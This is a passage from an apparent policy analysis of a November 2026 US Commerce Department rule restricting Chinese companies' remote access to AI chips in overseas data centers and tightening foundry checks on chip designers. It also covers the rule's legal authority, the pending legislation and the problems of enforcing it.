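BIS also calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls," noting that exporters already needed a license to ship covered chips "for" companies headquartered in China. The word "for" could arguably cover chips in a data center built for one Chinese customer. If a small cloud company buys 36,000 chips because ByteDance has agreed to rent all of them, BIS could say the chips were always for ByteDance, no matter who owned them. The argument is much weaker if a cloud company bought chips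 for its general business and later rented some to a customer from Shanghai.

I think the case that these rentals were legal before the November rule is considerably stronger. BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US controls did not bar such access before this rule. When BIS addressed AI training directly in May 2025, it warned about models for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. That warning would have been strangely narrow if every large rental to a Chinese company had already needed a license. BIS also calls the restrictions in the November rule "new," and it is giving existing providers 90 days to apply for a license instead of telling them to stop.

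Some earlier rentals could still have been illegal for reasons unrelated to the new rule, for example if the operator had a hidden Chinese parent or knew that a customer was training a model for military intelligence.

The dispute has practical consequences even if BIS never prosecutes anyone over it. The EAR forbid companies to sell, finance or service an item if they know that someone exported it illegally. If the original shipments were violations, a bank that lends against the servers or a firm that repairs them could be breaking the rules too. An operator that applies for a license by February also has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers. Even if it believes its past rentals were legal, it may be giving BIS evidence for a case against it if BIS disagrees.

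### An invented case

An American cloud company owns a data center in Johor, Malaysia, with several thousand H100s. It got them without a license under the exclusion for American companies, which requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In December 2026, a Singaporean software company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Hangzhou asks to rent 500 of the H100s to train a chatbot. The data center has no other Chinese customers and no links to other sites.

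**The first 500 chips need no license.** Their total is 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP, which is under the limit. The customer still counts as Chinese because of its parent, even though it is a Singaporean company and its engineers may all work in Singapore. The cloud company should keep a record of what it learned about the customer's ownership and how it calculated the total.

**In March 2027, the customer asks for 1,000 chips in all, and the cloud company needs a license.** The total would be 15,832,000 TPP. No chips would move, and the cloud company would still be American, but the exclusion that let it import the chips applies only to the destination control. The company could rent the customer about 250 more chips without a license and apply for a license for the rest.

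If the data center had B200s instead, the first 500 would total 18,000,000 TPP and need a license immediately. If another Chinese company were already renting 300 H100s there, the cautious approach of adding customers together would bring the total to 800 chips and put the first request over the limit too. Moving half of the 1,000 chips to the company's Singapore site would not remove the need for a license if the two sites were linked and worked as one. If the customer wanted all 1,000 only to recommend products on a shopping site, no license would be needed as long as the reporting requirements were met.

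If the customer had been using 1,000 chips before November 19, the cloud company would have had until February 17 to get a license. If the cloud company provided the 1,000 chips from a data center in Virginia instead of Johor, it would apparently not need a license under this control.

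## What changes for chip designers and the factories that make their chips?

The November 2026 rule also affects companies that design their own chips and pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, to produce them. Since January 2025, foundries have had to treat nearly every modern processor as a controlled AI chip unless someone BIS trusts vouches for it. BIS has now ruled out two of the three ways of vouching if the designer is in China, in one of the five newly listed countries, or in any other country where covered chips require a license. So a small designer in Singapore or Malaysia may need BIS's approval, or a license, to receive a chip unrelated to data centers.

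### How a designer can get around the chip controls

In principle, the controls cover a company's own design as fully as Nvidia's, because 3A090 depends on performance, not brand. But a foundry often can't tell how powerful its customer's chip will be. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the foundry rule, it explained that contracts may forbid a foundry to study the design file, and that performance is hard to work out even from the file.

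Packaging creates another loophole. A foundry makes dies, the small pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. A packager then encloses them and connects them to memory and sometimes to each other. A designer can order a modest die from the foundry and hire a separate packager to combine it with other parts into a product that exceeds the 3A090 thresholds.

The best-known case involves the Chinese designer Sophgo and Huawei, which US rules have largely cut off from advanced foundries since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest foundry. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. It is unproven that Sophgo knowingly acted for Huawei, but the Bureau of Industry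 and Security (BIS) added it to the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo was one of 16 companies listed, two of them in Singapore, in an action that BIS describes as related to the foundry rule.

Policy analyst Gregory Allen wrote in 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million dies for this Huawei processor. Each processor has roughly a third of an H100's TPP. If that figure is right, the dies could have provided about as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. However, Huawei still had to obtain memory for the dies, and some would have failed in packaging.

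### The January 2025 rule

BIS had tried a lighter approach in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, it put two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List and required foundries to get a license before supplying them or anyone acting on their behalf. The license requirement helps only if the foundry knows who is behind an order. BIS also told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

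By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 TPP per billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip would need only about 24 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800. This estimate is rough because a smaller chip still needs transistors for storage and connections, but it suggests that 50 billion was much too high.

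Under the 2025 rule, BIS presumes that an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" falls under 3A090 and is meant for data centers. The term covers logic chips (those that process data instead of storing it) made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a newer one. Foundries introduced those processes in the mid-2010s, so the presumption covers the main processors in most current phones and laptops as well as AI chips.

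The presumption binds only foundries and packagers. Once a designer has received its chips, it can classify them by their actual performance and sell them accordingly. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, therefore expects the rule to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packager.

A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways. The last column shows the position after November 2026.

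| Who vouches for the chip | What they must show | Open to a designer based in Singapore or Malaysia? |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's performance is below the 3A090.a thresholds | Yes, if it can get that status |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Country Group D:5 and Macau | The finished chip's transistor count is below the limit | No |
| An approved packager that packages the chip | The finished chip's transistor count is below the limit | No |

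The transistor limit is 30 billion for the finished chip, including all the dies in the package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff. By comparison, Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has 19 billion. BIS relies on the manufacturing process and the transistor count because factories can check both without depending on the designer's claims about speed. A foundry knows which process it used and can work out the count with the packager.

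### Approved and authorized designers

Approved designers are companies that US officials have vetted and put on a list. The original list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm, Sony and Taiwan's MediaTek. None was based in Southeast Asia or Brazil. A separate list named 24 approved packagers, among them KESM Industries of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* points out that BIS has no equivalent list of approved foundries.

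Authorized designers qualify without that vetting if they give the foundry certain information and have their headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which contain most of America's close allies. They must not be in China or have a parent company there. The foundry reports to BIS every quarter on what it has made for each authorized designer and how much. It also fills out a questionnaire on whether the designer is a genuine business.

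This status was meant to be temporary. Designers could originally keep it until April 13, 2026, without applying for approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. After that date, only designers that have applied will keep the status, and only for 180 days after applying unless the bureau approves them. A designer that applies on the last day and isn't approved will lose the status around June 29, 2027.

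In its paperwork estimates, BIS projected that the extension would lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. These figures give little reason to think approval is automatic, though they may not cover the same applicants.

### What the November 2026 rule removes

BIS has withdrawn both methods based on transistor counts for some designers, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The change applies to designers that are located in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five newly listed countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Morrison Foerster also reports that the rule narrows the options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on their location or their parent's headquarters.

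The test applies to the chip's designer, not to where the packager is based, so KESM in Malaysia can presumably still vouch for a Japanese company's chip but not for a Malaysian company's.

이 says the change targets Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia, keep each chip's transistor count below the limit, and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make the chips. That would be a weakness in the 2025 rule, since a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can apparently exceed a TPP of 4,800. An accurate transistor count would then have cleared a chip that should have needed a license. BIS gives a broader reason, saying that the change provides "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced factories elsewhere.

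The change could matter even more for designers in China. Before November, a Chinese company with an ordinary phone processor could have TSMC make it and an approved packager confirm the transistor count. Xiaomi's TSMC-made XRING O1, with about 19 billion transistors, would have been well under the limit. Now Chinese designers can't use transistor counts, and the 2025 rule already barred companies headquartered or with an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau from approved and authorized status. If 이's account is complete, they can no longer overcome the presumption, and foundries need a license to supply them with any chip made on a 16-nanometer or newer process. BIS could still grant licenses for phone and car chips. But 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, says the purpose is to stop Chinese designers from getting around the controls through factories in other countries,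 which suggests that the effect is intentional.

### What this means for a designer in Singapore or Malaysia

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has been in Country Group A:1 or A:5, so a company headquartered in either country can't be an authorized designer. It has to become an approved designer or depend on licenses.

To be approved, a company sends BIS details of its ownership and products and agrees to on-site reviews. A committee of US agencies then considers the company's record of complying with export controls, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other companies and its home country's export controls. A startup has little record to show. An application from Singapore or Malaysia is likely to be harder than one from Japan, because BIS has just said that the risk of diversion in those two countries is unacceptable. Under the 2025 rule, a failed application creates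 no new license requirement, and the company can apply again.

A hypothetical, locally owned company in Singapore designs a chip for cameras that inspect products on assembly lines. The chip has 8 billion transistors, no high-bandwidth memory and a TPP of 400, one-twelfth of the main 3A090 threshold. A Taiwanese foundry makes it on a 12-nanometer process, and an approved Taiwanese packager finishes it and ships it to Singapore.

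Until November 2026, the packager could ship the camera chip without a license by attesting that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Because of where the designer is, that attestation no longer counts. The packager must presume that the chip is an AI chip for data centers, so it needs a license to send one to a Singaporean company. If the chips reach Singapore, the presumption no longer applies, and the company can sell them to a Malaysian factory without a license because their actual TPP is only 400.

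The company might avoid the problem by having the packager ship directly to customers in a country such as Germany. A foundry or packager that can't overcome the presumption must meet the license requirements for 3A090.a chips, but those requirements no longer apply worldwide. A shipment from Taiwan to a German customer may therefore need no license even if the presumption still applies, unless BIS has written a separate requirement for foundries. A company that wants to test its own chips in Singapore before selling them would still need a license.

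The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception is unlikely to help, because the 2025 rule allowed its use for 3A090.a chips only if they came from approved or authorized designers. The company could also redesign its chip for an older process, such as 28 nanometers, which the presumption doesn't cover, but the chip would be larger and use more power.

The status of foreign companies' local offices is less clear. Intel and AMD are both on the approved list, and both have chip designers in Malaysia. In its comments on the foundry rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, asked BIS to confirm that approval extends to wholly owned subsidiaries. The answer matters more now because, if a subsidiary in Penang counts as the designer and its parent's approval doesn't cover it, the foundry can no longer rely on a transistor count instead.

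### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association's main complaint about the 2025 rule was that it covered too many harmless chips. The association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be used in AI training. It suggested that BIS could exclude chips with high-bandwidth memory from the exemption if it was worried about them. The Singaporean camera chip would have qualified for the exemption.

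The association also objected to the paperwork for prototypes. Small designers often share a "multi-project wafer", a single disc of silicon on which a foundry makes trial versions of several companies' chips. Each design yields a few hundred dies, too few to be useful for AI, but the rule applied to each submission. The association proposed exempting these wafers or, failing that, up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer. Startups are especially likely to need the exemption, since few can afford a whole production run to test a design.

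Other objections concerned how the attestations would work in practice:

- A foundry needed the packager's attestation about the finished chip before it could send over the dies. At that point there was no finished chip to examine, so the packager could only attest to the planned design.
- Chipmakers add "dummy" transistors that do no computing but help them make the surface of a chip even. The rule did not say whether these counted toward the limit.
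- Foundries make test chips to check their own processes, and the presumption applied to those too.

These are mostly requests for adjustments, and BIS could grant several without weakening the rule much. The 10-billion exemption looks particularly safe for chips without high-bandwidth memory, because even at the H100's ratio such a chip would have a TPP of only about 2,000. (BIS might also want to limit performance relative to area.)

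BIS justified the 2025 rule by saying that companies had asked for clearer guidance and that its earlier warnings had not stopped evasion. It said the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical", citing persistent attempts by Chinese companies to use intermediaries and shell companies. The presumption puts the burden on a few foundries and packagers, which are easier for officials to monitor than hundreds of designers.

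Most early reaction to the November changes has come from Korea. 이 warns that they could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers, six of which are on the original approved list. Most of the designers that relied on transistor counts were small and lacked approved status, so Samsung may lose little unless it also loses Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises designers, foundries and packagers to consider raising concerns with BIS during the comment period. The obvious request for designers in Southeast Asia is the small-chip exemption that the Semiconductor Industry Association sought in 2025.

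## Does the law allow this rule, and who can change it?

BIS has clear legal authority over chip shipments, and that authority covers the destination control and much of the remote-access control. Its authority is less certain when a data center already has its chips and starts renting them to a Chinese company, because the chips don't move. Judges may never settle the question, since Congress has exempted export rules from most court review. President Trump can change the rule faster than anyone else. A bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access has passed the House but not the Senate.

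### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

BIS writes the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It cited the same law for the foundry rule (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, Federal Register, 2025). The Act requires the president to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items under US jurisdiction, by foreigners as well as Americans. The Commerce Secretary exercises these powers on the president's behalf.

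Under the Act, officials can restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security, or restrict them to further US foreign policy (U.S. Code). The Bureau of Industry and Security's case for the rule fits these grounds, because it argues that large amounts of computing power can produce AI models that help to develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. The Act also says officials should first consider the full impact on the US economy and go no further than necessary. Companies can quote that passage in their comments, but they would struggle to get a judge to enforce it.

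The destination control is the easy legal case because it applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS has long set license requirements by country.

The Act also gives the president power over what Americans do, wherever they are, in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. This power applies even when no item moves, so BIS could presumably use it to stop an American cloud company from renting computers to a Chinese intelligence service. But it doesn't cover ordinary commercial rentals, or a Malaysian operator with no American staff. For those, BIS has to rely on its power over items.

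### Why BIS could act without asking for comments first

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Most agencies must publish a proposal, take comments and then wait 30 days before a new rule takes effect, unless they show good cause for skipping these steps.

Congress exempted nearly everything BIS does under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual rulemaking requirements (U.S. Code). BIS therefore didn't need an emergency to justify releasing a rule on a Monday and putting it into effect that Thursday, and it didn't have to take comments afterward.

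An earlier law, the Export Administration Act, had the same exemption as the 2018 Act, but it also included a statement of Congress's intentions about public participation (U.S. Code). The corresponding section of the 2018 Act has no such statement.

Congress kept one check for itself. The president must give the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advance notice of any proposed amendment to the EAR, with reasons. The committees can object but cannot veto the amendment.

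### Is renting out a chip a transfer?

The Export Control Reform Act defines an export as the "shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country, according to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4801*. The Act does not mention remote access. A customer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Malaysia receives neither the server nor its design, and BIS reasoned in essentially this way in 2009.

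BIS has avoided the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. If a supplier ships servers to Malaysia knowing that the data center will rent most of them to ByteDance, that shipment is a reexport, and BIS is attaching a condition to it based on how the buyer will use the servers. BIS has done this for decades with equipment that might go into missile programs. A challenge to this part of the control would probably fail.

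The harder case is a data center that bought its chips in 2024 for local banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. BIS needs the rental to count as an in-country transfer, which the Act defines as "a change in the end-use or end user" of an item within the same foreign country (U.S. Code). The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* is nearly identical. Neither definition requires the item to move or change owners, which considerably strengthens BIS's position.

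BIS could argue that the end user has changed from the operator to the Shanghai company. But that argument contradicts its 2009 view of cloud customers, and it would let a Malaysian operator claim the exclusion for American end users by renting its machines to an American company. A challenger could add that a user in Shanghai is not "within the same foreign country" as a server in Malaysia, although BIS could reply that the phrase refers to the server.

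The safer argument is that the end use has changed, and BIS seems to have chosen it. Morrison Foerster describes the control as covering a change from a permitted end use to providing access above the limit. Similarly, if a machine shop stops making tractor parts and starts making missile parts, its lathe has the same owner and location, but its end use has plainly changed.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the missile parts are a different product, while two customers could run the same program on the same chips. Under the remote-access control, only the customer headquartered in China would change the end use. An operator could argue that it rented out computers before and still does. BIS could answer that a machine's use includes who benefits from it, especially when the control is meant to keep computing power from certain companies. BIS has the slightly stronger argument.

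Its position is weakest on existing rentals, where neither the use nor the user has changed.

The Act also requires the president to apply controls regardless of the "nature of the underlying transaction", such as a purchase order or a joint venture. A company therefore can't avoid the controls by disguising a transfer as some other kind of deal. This doesn't help BIS with the basic problem, because there still has to be an export, reexport or transfer.

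Supporters of stricter controls have made statements that a challenger could use, though they are weak evidence. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the House bill on remote access, told Congress that physical export controls don't apply to remote access, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. But he was describing the rules then in force. The Senate sponsors wrote that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access", in the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), but a law can cover something without mentioning it explicitly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its old position on cloud computing.

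### Could a company challenge the rule in court?

A company that wants to challenge a federal rule normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, arguing that the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers. The exemption for export controls also rules out such suits, so a data center operator can't ask a judge to strike down the 12,000,000 TPP limit on the grounds that BIS explained it badly.

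Companies can still argue that a rule violates the Constitution or that an agency acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Entity List designation of Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang that BIS had listed over forced labor. Esquel argued that the 2018 Act did not allow listings for human rights reasons, but the court held that a company making this kind of argument must show that the agency plainly violated a clear and specific prohibition. The Act does not prohibit treating a large rental as a change in end use, so a similar suit against the remote-access control would probably fail.

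An operator would have a better chance if BIS tried to penalize it. The exemption doesn't cover civil penalties, which require a hearing. The operator could argue at that hearing that its rental was not a transfer. In a criminal case, prosecutors would also have to prove that the operator broke the law willfully, which is difficult when the law's meaning is in doubt. But few operators will want to test this, because a company that depends on new Nvidia chips has a lot to lose from fighting the agency that licenses them, even if it wins.

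### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers that the president must control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a location other than the item's, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

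BIS would no longer have to find a shipment or a change in use. It could regulate the rental itself:

| Situation | BIS's power under current law | Under the bill, if the Secretary finds a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to a data center abroad that it knows will have large Chinese customers | Clear | Clear |
| A data center abroad takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive | Arguable | Clear |
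| A data center abroad keeps serving the same Chinese customer | Doubtful | Clear |
| A company in China rents ordinary commercial computing power in Virginia | Apparently none | Clear |

The last row would be the biggest change. An in-country transfer must take place in a foreign country, so BIS can't use its power over these transfers to control chips in the United States, but the bill's definition applies wherever the chips are.

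Even the bill might leave a gap, because the 2018 Act generally does not treat a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary might therefore be able to rent chips in Virginia, at least if none of its users were foreigners.

The bill would not itself require anyone to get a license. BIS would have to write new regulations or amend the November 2026 rule, and keep two congressional committees informed about the security risk and the likely economic effects. BIS would not need the committees' approval.

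The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* dates the last action on the House bill to January 13, and the Associated Press mentioned only House passage when it covered the rule in November. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

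The rule may have made the bill seem less urgent, since BIS has already done much of what the sponsors wanted. But BIS could repeal the rule as easily as it issued it. Passing the bill would not change that, because the bill gives BIS authority over remote access without setting a minimum level of control.

Other pending bills would affect the rule less. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill might give BIS useful information, but it would not change who needs a license.

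### What BIS can change after the comment period

Anyone, including foreign companies and governments, can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Companies can file a confidential version alongside a public one if they give a legal reason for keeping the information private. A data center operator might do this to explain how much of its business comes from Chinese customers. But BIS, which enforces the rule, still receives the confidential version, so a cautious operator may prefer to have a trade association make its argument.

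BIS has no deadline for responding. If it takes a year, as it did with the October 2022 chip controls, data centers will still be waiting for answers long after their February deadline for getting licenses. BIS could help sooner by publishing guidance on how to count several Chinese customers or what makes data centers "linked". It can also loosen or tighten the controls without changing the rule, through its decisions on license applications.

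### The president and a trade deal

The 2018 Act gives its powers to the president, so Trump could order BIS to amend, suspend or repeal the rule. He could also order BIS to stop enforcing it, as the agency did with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

The United States has traded away an export control before. In September 2025, BIS issued another interim final rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. That November, when the rule had been in force for about six weeks, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a truce with China.

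BIS released the November 2026 rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, for the third time that year. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it" (Newsday). If Trump sympathizes with delaying export controls to protect the truce, he might also give some up for a better deal.

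Four days later Trump sounded much stricter. At a White House briefing, he said his administration was not letting companies put data centers in other countries, because China would take them all, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). He promised "tremendous penalties" for those that did but gave no details, and said he had not briefed his officials. Taken literally, this would go far beyond the rule, which lets American companies equip data centers in Malaysia without a license. Companies planning to build in the region can't safely assume the rule will stay as it is, or that any change will be in their favor.

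### Congress

Congress could write the rule into law, tighten it or repeal it, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule faster, with simple majorities, but the president can veto that too.

Lawmakers have shown more interest in strengthening the controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP and co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In a November 12 letter, senators had urged Commerce to address remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule covers remote access abroad and some smuggling, but does little about subsidiaries that use chips inside the United States.

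Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and are unlikely to be more lenient. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, pressed Trump in September over his dealings with Xi.

An investigation of Commerce by House Democrats may matter sooner than any new law. The senior Democrats on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Lutnick to provide records on the Megaspeed inquiry by December 1. They want to know whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department, EconoTimes reports.

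The two departments say that Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and that BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore that June. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. This account makes it less likely that Commerce dropped the case, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia tried to influence the case.

As the minority, the Democrats could not force Lutnick to answer. From January, their committees can issue subpoenas and can also ask him which companies are getting licenses under the new rule.

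## Can the rule be enforced?

BIS can probably enforce the rule against Nvidia, the big server makers and established cloud companies, which keep good records and have a lot to lose. It will have more trouble with small foreign companies that buy or rent chips on someone else's behalf. BIS has a modest budget and few people in Southeast Asia, so it relies on companies to check their own customers. Such checks failed to stop chips from being diverted in recent years.

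### Who has to check whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires checks at three points in the supply chain:

| Who makes the check | Whom they check | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporters and server makers | The buyer and the data center | Who owns them, where the servers will go, and whether large Chinese customers will use them |
| Data center operators | Companies that rent their chips | Where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and how much computing power they get |
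| Chip factories and packagers | The chip's designer | Where the designer and its ultimate parent are based, and whether BIS has approved it |

Chip factories have some experience with due diligence and reporting because the January 2025 foundry rule required both, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Many data center operators, however, have never had to ask who owns their customers' parent companies.

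In the rule's summary, BIS calls for "robust" checks without explaining what that means. The most detailed guide is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which predates the rule. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer receives an order for 500 H100 servers from an unfamiliar Malaysian company. Under the guidance, it would take roughly these steps:

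1. Look up when the buyer was founded. A company that first appeared after October 2022, when the chip controls began, deserves a closer look.
2. Trace the buyer's ownership. Refusing to name a parent company is a warning sign.
3. Get a signed certificate that identifies the end user and the intended use.
4. Get a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site has the right infrastructure.
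5. Visit the site or use an independent auditor.
6. If the buyer rents out computing power, ask it to confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

The fourth step may be the most useful, because electricity is hard to fake. The 500 servers would draw about 5 megawatts, and the local power company would know whether a site had a connection that large. But the connection would show only that the servers could run there. False records and dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case could defeat several of the other steps.

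The guidance also recommends extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. That threshold is too high for the new remote-access control, since 758 H100s need only about 1 megawatt. A supplier that followed the old guidance could overlook many sites large enough to exceed the new limit.

### Hidden owners, resellers and split rentals

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to identify their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, the people at the end of the ownership chain who own or control a company. These people can be hard to identify. A Singaporean startup might belong to a British Virgin Islands company owned by an investment fund with confidential investors. A data center can ask the startup for a chart of the whole chain and turn it away if it refuses. Verifying the chart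 is harder, because some of the companies on it may be registered in places that don't publish shareholders' names. Banks, which have much larger compliance departments, face the same problem with money laundering.

Resellers buy computing power in bulk and rent it to their own customers, whose names they may not want to give to a data center that could poach them. The 2025 guidance suggests that buyers promise to pass their EAR obligations on to their customers. BIS has put a similar condition on licenses for chip sales to China, requiring recipients to screen their own customers for unauthorized remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A promise does little if the reseller screens its customers poorly, so a careful operator would also want the right to audit the reseller and cut off those customers.

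When a Chinese company splits its rentals among unrelated operators, none of them can see the total. BIS can't calculate it from license applications either, because rentals below the limit don't need licenses. Better checks by operators would not help, since each rental is lawful.

It is also hard to check what a customer does with the chips, which matters for the exclusion for recommendation systems. Operators usually can't see their customers' programs, and many have promised not to look, but they can measure electricity use and network traffic. Training a large model tends to keep chips busy around the clock for weeks, while the load from recommending videos rises and falls with the number of people watching. But companies also train recommendation systems, so a steady load would be a reason to question the customer but wouldn't prove that the chips were being used for something else.

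These checks affect legal liability because the remote-access control depends on what a company knew. A supplier that made a serious effort and was still deceived has probably not violated it. Nvidia is already using a similar defense in the Megaspeed affair. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that during 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Jensen Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company hadn't known. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told it. Warning letters are among the easiest tools for BIS to use, and a supplier that has received one about a customer can hardly claim ignorance when that customer orders again.

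### What BIS has to work with

In March 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS. According to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, senators said this was 10.5 percent of the agency's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would cost more than ten times that, and BIS also has to control exports of other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

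Most public figures on staff and inspections predate the November 2026 draft. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024. As of 2025, one export control officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS made just over 1,500 site checks worldwide in fiscal 2023, for all kinds of goods. The New York Times counted 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. At one visit a week, an officer would need more than a year and a half to see them all, without inspecting any warehouses or smaller sites.

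Inspectors can take samples, which makes the number of chips less of an obstacle. ByteDance's cluster would have about 36,000 chips. If an operator had secretly removed 10 percent of them, an inspector who checked 30 positions at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). This works only if the inspector chooses the positions and can tell a working chip from a dummy. Reading serial numbers off labels is not enough, so the inspector should have the machines run a test.

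BIS officers also have no police powers abroad, so they need the local government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which stops suppliers from using license exceptions for it. If the government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, and the company may lose access to American goods.

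Licensing is under strain too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of license applications were waiting, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The destination control adds applications from most non-American buyers in five countries. If officials can't keep up, they will either delay legitimate projects or approve applications with little review.

Companies also have fewer chances to ask officials what the rules mean. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, writes that Commerce is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. With less guidance on a rule that leaves so many questions open, some companies will violate it by mistake, and investigating them will leave officials less time to pursue smugglers.

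One big advantage for BIS is that it has only a few big sellers to watch. Nvidia sells most AI chips, and a fairly small group of manufacturers builds most of the servers. BIS also has political reasons to be strict. Senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling on December 3, and Elizabeth Warren asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

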